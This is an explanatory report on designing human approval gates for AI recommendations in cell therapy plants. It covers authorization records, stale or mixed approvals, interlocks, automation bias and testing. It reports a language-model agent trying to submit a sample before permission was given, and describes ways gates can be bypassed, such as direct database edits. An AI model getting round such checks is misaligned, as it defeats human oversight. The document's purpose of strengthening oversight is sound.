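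## How a gate works from recommendation to action

If a plant requires a person to approve each harvest, its software must carry the recommendation from the forecast to the pump without any unnoticed changes. No published account appears to describe a gate doing this in a cell therapy plant. The closest working system, described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), let a language-model agent submit measurements to a real chemistry instrument within limits that a researcher had approved. The steps below combine parts of that system with draft GMP rules and with designs for controlling software agents. Nobody appears to have tested those designs on a GMP batch.

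### One harvest, step by step

The day-8 harvest and all its figures are invented for illustration. The patient needs at least 2 billion cells. At 08:00 the software reads a count of 1.9 billion in vessel 3, forecasts 2.2 billion by 14:00, and recommends harvesting then.

The software first saves a copy of the recommendation that nobody can edit. The copy contains the proposed action, the counts and sensor readings behind it, and the model's version. Harvest models can also use the quality of the starting cells, the donor's characteristics and the ingredients of the medium, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Cell and Gene Therapy Development*. The copy must include any of these the model used, because an investigator would need them to reproduce the forecast later.

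The software then computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the copy changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes putting the details into a standard form first, so that "14:00" and "2 pm" would give the same code. The hash protects only the details that go into it, so if the vessel number were left out, an approval for one patient's cells could unlock the pump for another patient's.

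Next, the system finds an eligible approver, in this case a production supervisor who is on shift, has current training and did not make the request. Even though the software wrote the recommendation, the system should also exclude anyone who entered or changed the data, or who configured the model. For example, a supervisor who misread the morning count as 1.9 billion when it was 1.4 billion will probably accept a forecast based on 1.9 billion.

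The 2025 draft of PIC/S's *Annex 11* includes a different kind of separation, in which people who do GMP work do not have administrator privileges. A small plant with one supervisor at night may need a remote approver, and the draft would require multifactor authentication for remote access to critical systems.

The supervisor sees the frozen copy, including the raw counts and the forecast's likely error, in a layout that should encourage checking. The supervisor can then accept, change or reject the recommendation. *Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation* (Amin, 2026) describes a pilot of this three-way choice, in which the tasks included classifying deviations. Reviewers had to justify every decision, and quality assurance staff separately reviewed outputs that were high-risk or had a confidence score below 0.8. The pilot used old, anonymized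 records in a test environment.

If the supervisor changes 14:00 to 18:00, the software has to save a new version with a new hash. The supervisor is now both author and approver of the proposal, so a sensible rule would let one person make small changes within preset limits and send larger ones to a second approver.

A rejection or change needs a written explanation because reviewers can make the same decision for different reasons. "The cells are clumping" may be evidence against the forecast, while "nobody is free to run the wash" describes a staffing problem. Without these explanations, a company might retrain a model that was right. Requiring them only for rejections makes approval quicker, so Amin's rule of a comment on every decision seems better.

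The supervisor signs at 09:00 by logging in again, and the system attaches the signature to the hash. The pump is due to start five hours later. By then the approval may be what *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) calls "authentic yet stale". The paper proposes a recheck immediately before the action, in which the system confirms that the content still matches, that the approver still has authority and that nobody has already used the approval. For a harvest, the system should also confirm that vessel 3 still holds the right batch and that the washing machine is ready.

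The system has to make these checks together, against a single authorization. Suppose a noon count produces a second version of the recommendation, and another supervisor approves it. Software that checks separately for a live approval and a current version could take the approval from one authorization and the version from the other. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) shows that item-by-item checks can accept such a mixture even when both approvals are genuine.

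A live cell count would make the recheck much stronger. Sensors can count cells without removing a sample, but *An Analysis of Monitoring Solutions for CAR T Cell Production* found little published about their use in GMP production. Most plants would probably have to rely on indirect readings such as glucose.

If every check passes, the system unlocks the pump and uses up the approval. *ZeroGate* (2026) calls this kind of approval a single-use pass for one exact action. The system then records the volume collected, because the approval doesn't show whether the harvest worked.

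### The authorization record

| Field | Harvest example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Action and target | Harvest batch 0417 from vessel 3 at 14:00 | Prevents use on another patient's cells |
| Evidence | Counts and sensor readings up to 08:00, donor data, medium lot | Lets an investigator reproduce the forecast |
| Versions | Recommendation 1 and its hash, model version, harvest procedure version | Ties the approval to what the supervisor saw |
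| People | Operator who entered the count; approver's name and role | Shows that requester and approver were separate |
| Decision | Approved, changed or rejected; reason; meaning and time of signature | Explains the choice |
| Validity | 13:30 to 15:30; lapses if the 14:00 forecast falls below 2 billion | Blocks outdated approvals |
| Use | Unique number, pump start time, volume collected | Prevents reuse and shows the result |

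Amin's log contained the AI's suggestion, the reviewer's decision and notes, a time stamp and a unique identifier. Those fields are enough for classifying a document. The record for a harvest also needs to include how long the approval is valid and the result of the harvest, because the harvest happens after the approval and can fail.

A complete audit trail includes events that never led to an authorization, such as unanswered recommendations and failed rechecks. The PIC/S draft requires systems to log every manual user interaction, with the old value, the new value and the reason for any change. A plant that logged only those interactions might have no record of a recommendation that nobody opened. If 40 of 500 recommendations a year expired unopened, the plant would have a staffing problem that did not appear in its approval records.

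Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format for such trails in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*. Their company's draft has two working implementations, and they consider it ready for early pilots. It includes an invented GMP example in which an agent reports low pressure in a sterile isolator and a Qualified Person releases the batch about eight hours later. The sample release message has no hash of the investigation, although the draft's example of a client approving an advertising campaign includes one. A hash would make it much easier to prove which version of the investigation the Qualified Person relied on.

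### Expiry and new data after signing

An approval needs a start time as well as an expiry time. If the pump started at 09:05, just after the supervisor signed, it would collect only about 1.95 billion cells, too few for the dose. If it started at 20:00, the culture would be six hours older than the supervisor had approved. The window of 13:30 to 15:30 allows for small delays without letting the cells change much.

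A shorter approval window is not always safer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests for reapproval tire people and encourage them to grant broad, lasting permissions. The window should therefore depend on how fast the culture changes, so an approval for a slow-growing culture could last longer.

New data can make an approval outdated before it expires, but the system cannot cancel the approval after every reading. With a glucose sensor like the FACER bioreactor's, that would cancel it within 10 seconds. The record therefore has to specify which changes cancel the approval. In this example, the approval lapses if the 14:00 forecast falls below 2 billion cells. It should also lapse if anyone corrects the morning count.

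If the limit is a percentage change, the system should compare each new value with the one the supervisor saw. Comparing it with the previous reading would miss a gradual decline, since ten successive drops of 3% lower the value by 26%.

The draft Annex 11 says that if someone changes a signed record, the record must clearly appear as unsigned. This protects the record, but the cell culture can deteriorate without any change to the record, so the plant also needs to recheck the culture.

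### When nobody answers

The supervisor has six hours to answer, which is the limit for harvest in the register of decisions. The system might send a reminder at 09:00, alert a second supervisor at 10:00 and call a manager at noon. If each of these three people fails to answer one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail one time in a thousand. A telephone outage or a fire drill could affect all of them at once, so the real failure rate would be higher.

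A person who receives the request late needs to understand it quickly. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes an escalation report that lists the recommendation, the checks it failed and the minimum additional information the system needs from a person. For the harvest, that information might be a fresh cell count.

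Under the draft Annex 11, a system needs an alarm if the product could be harmed unless someone acts. Acknowledging the alarm confirms only that someone has seen it and that appropriate action will follow. A supervisor can acknowledge an alarm and then be called away, so the system should keep escalating the alarm until someone makes a decision.

Shahid and colleagues allow a question to have a deadline and a default answer. At a review gate, the default must never be approval, because a step could then go ahead without human review. The record should also distinguish a rejection, which is a judgement about the harvest, from a failure to respond.

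### Why stopping can harm the cells

Cutting the power, which makes many machines safe, stops the mixing, heating and gas supply that keep the cells in a bioreactor alive. The medium holds so little oxygen that a dense culture can run short within minutes.

Glucose lasts longer. At the average growth per unit of glucose in the FACER study, a culture of 10 million cells per millilitre that doubles in a day would use about 38 millimoles of glucose per litre in that day. If the flow of medium stopped with 20 millimoles per litre in the vessel, the glucose would run out in about 12 hours. This illustrative calculation assumes steady consumption.

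The FACER batch whose flow stopped for half a day still reached the highest cell density of the six, which suggests that cells can survive an interruption. But this was one culture from one donor, and cell density doesn't measure how well the cells would work in a patient.

Locking the harvest pump should leave everything else running. The plant also needs a holding action, a set of steps that keeps the cells alive and leaves the harvest decision open. The quality unit approves these steps and their limits in advance, so the software can start them without a new authorization.

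For this harvest, the hold might control temperature, mixing and gas, add 50 mL of medium every four hours, and schedule another count at 18:00. The register allows 200 mL a day, which covers four additions. The hold could therefore last from 14:00 until 06:00 if the vessel has room and the culture has had no other medium that day. The plant would have to test how its own cells tolerate a 16-hour hold and accept the usual risks of a longer culture.

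The hardest choice is what to do if the hold runs out before anyone responds. The quality unit could decide beforehand that the machine will then harvest automatically if the cell count and viability are within limits. That may well be better than losing a patient's only batch, and the law does not require a person to approve the timing. But not responding would then have the same effect as approving, so the company should list the harvest as automatic after 06:00.

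Once the pump has started, finishing is usually safer than stopping, because cells stuck in the tubing have no gas supply. The gate therefore belongs before the pump starts, and the authorization should cover every step up to the next point where the cells can safely wait.

### When the network fails

If the hold depends on a central server, a network failure could prevent it from starting, so the controller beside the vessel should store the instructions and start the hold itself. In Liu and colleagues' system, the service on the instrument's computer uses heartbeats, which are regular signals that show a connection still works. A bioreactor's controller could start the hold after a minute without a heartbeat.

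If the supervisor signed before the failure, the controller may have a copy of the approval but cannot check whether someone has since withdrawn it. While the hold has hours left, the controller should wait. In a longer outage, two people at the vessel could approve the harvest on paper and unlock the pump with a key. They should check the batch, the count and the expiry time as the software would. Otherwise, someone could avoid those checks by unplugging a cable.

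A connection can also fail just after the system sends the harvest command, leaving it unclear whether the pump ran. Sending the command again could run the pump on an empty vessel. The system should check the vessel's weight before resending the command, and each command should have a unique number so that the controller can ignore duplicates.

### When two approvers disagree

Some plants may require two approvals for a risky decision, much as Shahid and colleagues suggest a two-reviewer vote for large refunds. Two votes can tie, so the plant should name a third person in advance. If one supervisor approves the harvest and the other rejects it, the plant should start the hold while the third person reads both supervisors' reasons and decides.

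Requiring two approvals also delays good harvests. If each supervisor wrongly rejects 10% of them, independently, 19% will receive at least one rejection.

If any one approval is enough, staff can keep asking until someone agrees. If three supervisors would each independently reject a bad harvest half the time, the chance that at least one approves it is 87.5%. The first rejection should therefore stand until a third person resolves the disagreement, and the software should not resubmit the same recommendation without new data.

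Batch release cannot depend on a vote, since the law gives that decision to the QP or the quality unit.

### Where enforcement sits

A plant can enforce a gate through a written procedure, a manufacturing execution system or an equipment interlock. A manufacturing execution system is software that guides staff through each production step and builds the batch record. An interlock physically or electronically prevents equipment from acting until certain conditions are met.

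| Enforcement | What prevents an unapproved harvest | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | Staff know that they must wait | Someone forgets or is in a hurry |
| Manufacturing execution system | The next step stays closed until the supervisor signs | Someone starts the pump from its own control panel |
| Equipment interlock | The pump cannot run without a valid approval | The interlock jams, or someone misuses the override key |

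US rules already point towards enforcement by software. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires companies to enforce the order of steps and, as appropriate, to check the device that sends an instruction. A device check could stop an office laptop from starting a pump. But these rules cover electronic records and do not require a lock on the pump itself.

A written instruction to a language model is an even weaker control than a procedure for staff. In *TSASSISTANT*, which presents a system for assessing the safety of drug targets, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe instructions to a model as "soft constraints" that do not guarantee correct results, and they add checks in ordinary program code. An instruction never to harvest without approval is not a gate if the model can still send the harvest command.

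Liu and colleagues' system ran checks on both the laboratory server and the instrument's own computer. During the main experiment, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them, nine on the server and three at the instrument. One call was refused for lack of human permission, because the agent tried to submit a sample before the researcher had enabled it to act. Most of the others were stopped to prevent duplicate requests or conflicts over the instrument. This is useful evidence that such checks can work on real equipment, but it includes only one blocked attempt to act without permission.

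The researcher approved the limits once and did not sign off on each measurement. At one point the agent submitted 13 samples over almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. This arrangement resembles the register's automatic feeding within limits more than its harvest gate.

The experiment also exposed a way around the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to raise the maximum number of measurements from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend approved limits, so the change went directly into the database. The change was legitimate, but anyone with the same access could have made a harmful one. A gate needs a built-in way to make amendments, or staff will bypass it. The researchers did not test the emergency stop.

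Cell therapy equipment can be controlled centrally. *Enhancing CAR T‐cell therapy manufacturing efficiency through semi‐automated bioprocessing* describes a laboratory study that ran three cell-processing instruments through DeltaV, an industrial control system, using cells from three healthy donors. The study did not test a review gate, but a plant could connect an interlock to similar controls.

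For harvest, it is probably best to divide the checks between two systems. The manufacturing execution system checks the authorization and issues the single-use pass. The controller at the vessel then checks the batch, the time and the condition of the culture before it unlocks the pump, even if someone uses the local panel. Romero-Obon and colleagues likewise separate the layer where people review outputs from the one that carries out approved decisions. Classifying a deviation involves no equipment that could be locked, so the quality software has to keep the proposed class from taking effect until it is authorized.

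An interlock can also jam and trap cells that a supervisor has approved for harvest, so the plant needs an emergency key. A written procedure should require two people to use the key and to record why they used it. Because the key bypasses the gate, the quality unit should review every use before releasing the batch.

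## How well people catch wrong recommendations

An interlock can keep the harvest pump locked until a supervisor signs, but it can't stop the supervisor from signing a bad recommendation. How often that happens depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects or corrects. Nobody appears to have published a catch rate for a cell therapy plant. The nearest figures come from inspectors who look for particles in vials of injectable drugs and from doctors who get advice from AI. Inspectors' catch rates range from under 5% for very small particles to over 95% for large ones. Inexperienced radiologists who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the right answer about 20% of the time.

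### What vial inspectors find

FDA's draft guidance *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021) tells manufacturers to inspect every container and reject any with visible particles. The industry guide *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking at each container for about five seconds against a white background and five against a black one.

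Drug makers have long treated the result of an inspection as a matter of probability. Knapp and Kushner (1980), in *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures*, set out a way to evaluate how injectable drugs are inspected. In what is now called the Knapp test, people inspect the same set of vials at least ten times to measure how often they detect each kind of defect.

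Size is the most important factor in whether inspectors see a particle. *Filling the Pharmacopeial Gaps of Visual Inspection* (Narhi, Bou-Assaf and colleagues, 2021) summarises studies in which researchers added plastic beads to containers. Inspectors had less than a 5% chance of detecting a bead smaller than 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). For most beads larger than 200 micrometres, the chance was more than 95%.

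Estimates for the sizes in between differ. Narhi and colleagues put the chance of detection at 70% for particles of 50 to 100 micrometres. A Pfizer inspection expert quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Particle detection pits man against machine* put it at 40% for 100 micrometres, and Posset and colleagues expect it to reach 70% only at 150 micrometres. Different test conditions may explain some of the variation. Fedorowicz, Zerr and colleagues (2025), in *Definition of Particle Visibility Threshold in Parenteral Drug Products*, found that the container and the fill volume affect what inspectors can see.

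The same inspector can therefore catch nearly all defects of one kind and almost none of another. The same is probably true of people reviewing recommendations. A supervisor will almost certainly question a forecast that puts the harvest three days too early, but a nine-hour error doesn't stand out.

A perfect score on an inspection test can also overstate how well people catch defects. In *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* (Jambon, Forat and colleagues, 2024), three pharmacy technicians inspected 16 vials by hand and found every defect, while an automated system missed 176 out of 300. But the technicians had trained on the same collection of vials, the defects were large, and ten of the 16 vials were defective, so they had good reason to expect defects. They made only 30 inspections of defective vials, so the result is compatible with a true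 miss rate of nearly 10%.

Cell therapies are harder to inspect than clear solutions because they are cloudy suspensions. For such products, Posset and colleagues recommend additional tests that destroy some of the containers, but this is impractical when the batch is one patient's dose. Narhi and colleagues say inspection methods need to be adapted further for cell and gene therapies.

Vial inspectors also have an advantage over most reviewers at a gate, because they judge each vial without seeing a proposed answer first.

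### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation with less checking than the evidence warrants. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

The review's clearest estimate comes from an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

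Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A radiologist who gives the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion has caught the error, so the 20% and 46% are close to being catch rates as the term is used for review gates. Some of the misses may not be due to automation bias, since radiologists also make mistakes without advice.

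More recent experiments have used recommendations from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment in which researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of them the researchers had added errors to three of the six recommendations.

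Physicians who received unaltered advice chose the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice included errors. Both averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could ignore the advice.

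*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI advice.

Doctors can also underuse good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Reviewers who behaved this way at a gate would reject many correct recommendations.

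Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial that compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. The researchers found no systematic difference, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial did not measure how many errors the physicians would have caught.

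The diagnostic experiments are probably a better guide to deviation classification than to harvest timing. A quality reviewer who reads a summary and a proposed class does something fairly similar to a doctor who reads a case and a proposed diagnosis. A supervisor at harvest, however, can order a cell count, and its result does not depend on how confidently the recommendation is worded.

### Why reviewers miss errors

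Wrong recommendations should be much rarer at a review gate in production than in these experiments, where 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong. Suppose a harvest model makes 500 recommendations a year, 2% of them wrong, and five supervisors share the reviews equally. Each supervisor sees, on average, two wrong recommendations a year and 98 good ones. Because careful checking almost always ends in approval, supervisors can easily begin to check less carefully over time.

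For *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, O'Connell interviewed two consultants who make this argument about drug manufacturing. One of them, Brice Dreamer, thinks that when a tool is right 99% of the time, the 1% of errors can be more troublesome because users trust the tool too much. That is plausible, but it is a consultant's judgement, and none of the experiments described above tested it by varying how often the advice was wrong.

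Reviewers under time pressure should catch fewer wrong recommendations, because people under a heavy mental load tend to rely on shortcuts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people asked repeatedly for approval stop paying close attention to what they approve. People also defer more to software when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A supervisor who has an hour to approve a formulation volume and needs 50 minutes to repeat the measurements may well trust the software instead.

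Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent wording or citations as a sign of accuracy. Reviewers might likewise trust an incorrect deviation summary because it has a confident tone and a correct batch number. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent wording makes automation bias more likely.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that showing people the reasons for an AI output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice. This may be because an explanation often repeats the evidence behind the error. If someone typed 1.9 billion cells instead of 1.4 billion, a chart of the forecast will show a smooth curve through the wrong number. The supervisor would find the original cell image far more useful.

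Loss of skill takes longer to develop, and the diagnostic trials were far too short to measure it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for the times they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect, citing evidence from fields including software development and essay writing. A new supervisor who has never timed a harvest without a forecast might not recognise a bad forecast.

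### How a better model can lower the catch rate

A better model can lower the catch rate even if reviewers stay just as careful, because it may mainly eliminate the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones. In the illustrative table below, an attentive reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, while an inattentive reviewer catches 10% of both.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Old model, attentive reviewer | Better model, attentive reviewer | Better model, inattentive reviewer |
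|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 66 | 18 | 4 |
| Catch rate | 66% | 45% | 10% |
| Errors that take effect | 34 | 22 | 36 |

With an attentive reviewer, the better model lowers the catch rate from 66% to 45%, but fewer errors take effect. A company that judged its reviewers by catch rate alone would wrongly conclude that the gate had got worse. If the better model also makes the reviewer inattentive, slightly more errors take effect than before, even though the model makes 60% fewer errors.

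### What the Swedish mammography trial did differently

A Swedish breast cancer screening trial showed that AI and people can do better together than people alone. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

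In breast cancer screening, AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it.

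*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. In every case a radiologist examined the images and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, so the procedure was quite unlike approving an AI's answer.

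The software could also mark suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. This let them form their own view, although not a fully independent one, because they could already see the risk score.

Radiologists were told to recall women whose examinations were in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, so they needed a reason to overrule the software's warning. They could also refer difficult cases to a meeting where two colleagues decided together. At a harvest gate, approving is usually the easiest response, so inattention favors approval, whereas in screening it favored recall.

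The readers were experienced too. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Nobody with two years' experience or less could read examinations alone.

The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it cannot show which of these features helped. It also doesn't report how often the radiologists caught wrong AI scores. It does show that any automation bias among them was not strong enough to cancel out the software's benefits.

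Removing the human reader from low-risk cases has had less clear results. In a breast-screening trial by Elías-Cabot and others, no person read the examinations that the AI classified as low risk. With standard digital mammography, this approach found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women but increased recalls. Overall, it did not meet the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading.

A cell therapy plant could borrow parts of the Swedish design by having a supervisor read the raw cell counts first and having the software send the riskiest harvests to two people. But the results may not carry over. The developers of the mammography software trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, whereas the FACER harvest forecast had six runs. The Swedish software also took over work from a second radiologist, while many plants probably have only one supervisor on duty.

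### Warnings and independent judgement

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial of one remedy for automation bias. In the trial, 72 physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

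The traffic light, which the researchers call a nudge, also gave the physicians what was in effect a second opinion, because it was based on the average rating of three other language models. That could work for deviation summaries, but if the models all made the same mistake, a green light would make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

Drug makers already use a version of this for automated inspection. Posset and colleagues describe a "grey channel" for containers that a machine cannot classify clearly, for example because an air bubble looks like a particle. These containers go through inspection again after the bubbles have had time to disappear. The equivalent at harvest would be counting the cells again when the forecast is uncertain.

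Asking reviewers to judge before they see the recommendation should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. The Swedish trial included a partial version of this approach but did not test it separately. Visual inspectors in drug manufacturing already judge for themselves because nobody shows them an answer. No published study seems to have tested the approach for software recommendations in a manufacturing plant.

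It would be easy to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's recommendation. The supervisor could enter a preferred harvest time based on the cell counts before the software shows its own. For a deviation, the reviewer could read the operator's note and alarm log and choose a class before seeing the proposed one. The system should keep both the first and final answers. If reviewers often change a correct answer to match a wrong recommendation, the company has direct evidence of automation bias.

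### Two reviewers

A second person helps, but usually less than you would expect from simple arithmetic. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In their own interim results, two radiologists without AI found 5.1 per 1,000, so the second reader may account for somewhat under a tenth of the cancers found.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and either can stop a harvest. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But if half the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, together they catch only 75%, because the first reviewer has already caught more of the errors that the second finds.

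In a worked example from *Evaluation of Visual Inspection in Parenteral Products* (Das, 2020), three people each inspect 100 vials three times. They misjudge one borderline vial in eight of its nine inspections, so a fourth inspector would probably misjudge it too.

Drug manufacturers already use second checks. Jambon and colleagues say that two trained operators normally inspect each unit in French hospital production, unless a machine does it. Larger manufacturers commonly inspect every container and then check a random sample of those that passed. A cell therapy company could similarly ask someone who had not seen the original decisions to reclassify a random sample of approved deviation classifications.

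The two reviewers should use different evidence where possible. Posset and colleagues warn that a machine that misses a defect once will probably miss it again. Similarly, two supervisors who read the same incomplete summary are likely to miss the same omission, while a second reviewer who starts from the alarm log has a fair chance of finding it.

### Workload limits and required reasons

Posset and colleagues suggest that people doing visual inspection take a break of at least five minutes after every 30 minutes and inspect for no more than four hours in total. They present these limits as good practice but give no experimental evidence of how much the limits improve detection.

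This advice would suit a reviewer who works through a long queue of deviations. It matters less for harvest approvals, because there are few of them. An interruption or a night shift is a more likely reason for a supervisor to miss a harvest error.

Requiring fewer approvals may work better than requiring many. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared seven levels of human involvement in an AI system that carries out research. People who stepped in at a few important points got better results than those who had to approve every stage. But the comparison covered only ten machine-learning topics and measured the quality of research papers, which is very different from catching a wrong recommendation about when to harvest cells.

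The clinical trials did not vary how many cases each person reviewed, so there is still no estimate of the size of the effect behind Ballerini's claim that people judge AI outputs much less well at high volume. A drop in the catch rate from 60% to 30% is only an assumption. A company could measure the effect by giving reviewers short and long queues with the same share of planted errors.

Requiring a reason for every decision has even less evidence behind it. Amin's pilot of AI in drug-plant validation required one but did not test whether this helped reviewers catch more errors. Visual inspectors record the type of defect when they reject a container, but they don't have to explain why they accept one. Someone who must justify 30 approvals a day will probably start pasting the same sentence. It would be more useful to require reviewers to enter a fact that the recommendation leaves out,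 such as the lowest temperature in the alarm log.

### Seeded errors

Drug manufacturing has the most experience with seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately placed among normal cases to measure how many of them people catch. To qualify as a visual inspector, a person examines a test set that mixes good containers with ones known to be defective. Posset and colleagues expect new inspectors to find every critical defect and to keep wrong rejections below a set limit, such as 5% to 10%. Inspectors should requalify at least once a year.

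The share of defects in the test set affects the result. Knapp's work supports a share of up to 25%, but Posset and colleagues say that test sets usually contain about 10% defects because people who expect many defects reject too much. The diagnostic trials planted errors in half of the cases, so they may have overstated how suspicious people are in ordinary work. Even 10% is far above the error rate of a good harvest model.

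Small manufacturers have trouble collecting enough real defects to test their inspectors. In *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set*, van den Born-Bondt, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe making test sets at a Dutch hospital that produces batches of 100 to 200 units. They put talc, glass, rubber and fibres into vials and numbered the vials with ink visible only under ultraviolet light. They considered the new sets much better than collected rejects, but they used them for only six qualifications and did not measure whether inspectors later found more defects.

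A cell therapy company could make seeded errors from old records. It might take a closed deviation, remove the temperature drop from the summary and propose classifying the deviation as "minor" instead of "major". Reviewers would still have the original alarm log, so a careful one could find the problem. For harvest decisions, the company could change one cell count in an old run and produce a new forecast from the altered data.

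An annual test has a serious weakness, though, because reviewers know they are taking it. Posset and colleagues doubt that an exam can reproduce end-of-shift fatigue, since nervousness keeps people alert. The test therefore measures what reviewers can catch when they are trying hard. To learn what they ordinarily catch, the company has to seed errors into routine work without announcing them.

Testing reviewers with deliberately wrong recommendations is fairly easy for deviations, because testers can put an altered old case in the normal queue. The software must identify the case as a test and stop it from affecting a real batch, even if the reviewer approves it. Harvest decisions are harder to test because supervisors know which cultures are in the plant and would notice an invented one, while a false recommendation for a real culture could delay a patient's treatment. A simulated shift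 is probably the best option for testing harvest decisions.

Routinely seeding errors would also help a company interpret its review records. Dreamer advises managers to investigate if corrections drop to zero or reviews suddenly become much faster, but either change could mean that the model has improved. If reviewers still catch the seeded errors, an improved model is the more likely explanation. The company could also use the results for the operator monitoring in draft Annex 22.

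## Testing that no gated action runs without approval

Seeded errors test whether a supervisor would reject a bad harvest, but not whether the pump can start without the supervisor's approval. The plant has to test separately that no action on its list can run without a valid, current authorization. For a harvest, that means an eligible person has approved this batch in this vessel, nobody has used the approval, it has not expired, and new data has not cancelled it.

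Gate coverage is the share of actions requiring authorization that the system blocks until they are authorized. The target must be 100%, because one pump that runs without approval can ruin a patient's only batch. Nobody appears to have published tests of gate coverage at a cell therapy plant. Such tests can use ordinary software validation methods, and FDA wrote much of its guidance on these methods for medical device makers.

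### From each decision to a test

The register for the hypothetical CAR-T run lists five kinds of decision that require a person to approve the software's recommendation. The table links each kind to a requirement, the place where it is enforced, and one of its tests.

| Decision | Requirement | Enforcement point | Example test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the collected cells | No run starts until the quality unit approves this collection | Manufacturing execution system | Try to open the first step without approval |
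| Add medium beyond the limits | No addition over 50 mL, or over 200 mL a day, without the supervisor | Feed pump controller | Request 51 mL, then five additions of 50 mL |
| Harvest | The pump runs only on a valid approval for this batch | Harvest pump controller | Send a start command from every panel and account |
| Set the formulation volume | The pump delivers only the approved volume | Formulation pump controller | Approve 40 mL, then send a command for 45 mL |
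| Classify a deviation | The proposed class has no effect until the quality unit approves it | Quality software | Try to close the deviation while the class is pending |

The table omits batch release because the software makes no recommendation at that step. Batch release still needs a similar test. Ofni Systems' *21 CFR 11.10(f)* gives release before quality approval as an example of what US rules on the order of steps should prevent.

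The draft Annex 11 from PIC/S would require companies to document the links between each requirement, its design and its tests. A test that nobody can trace to a requirement would not count towards validation.

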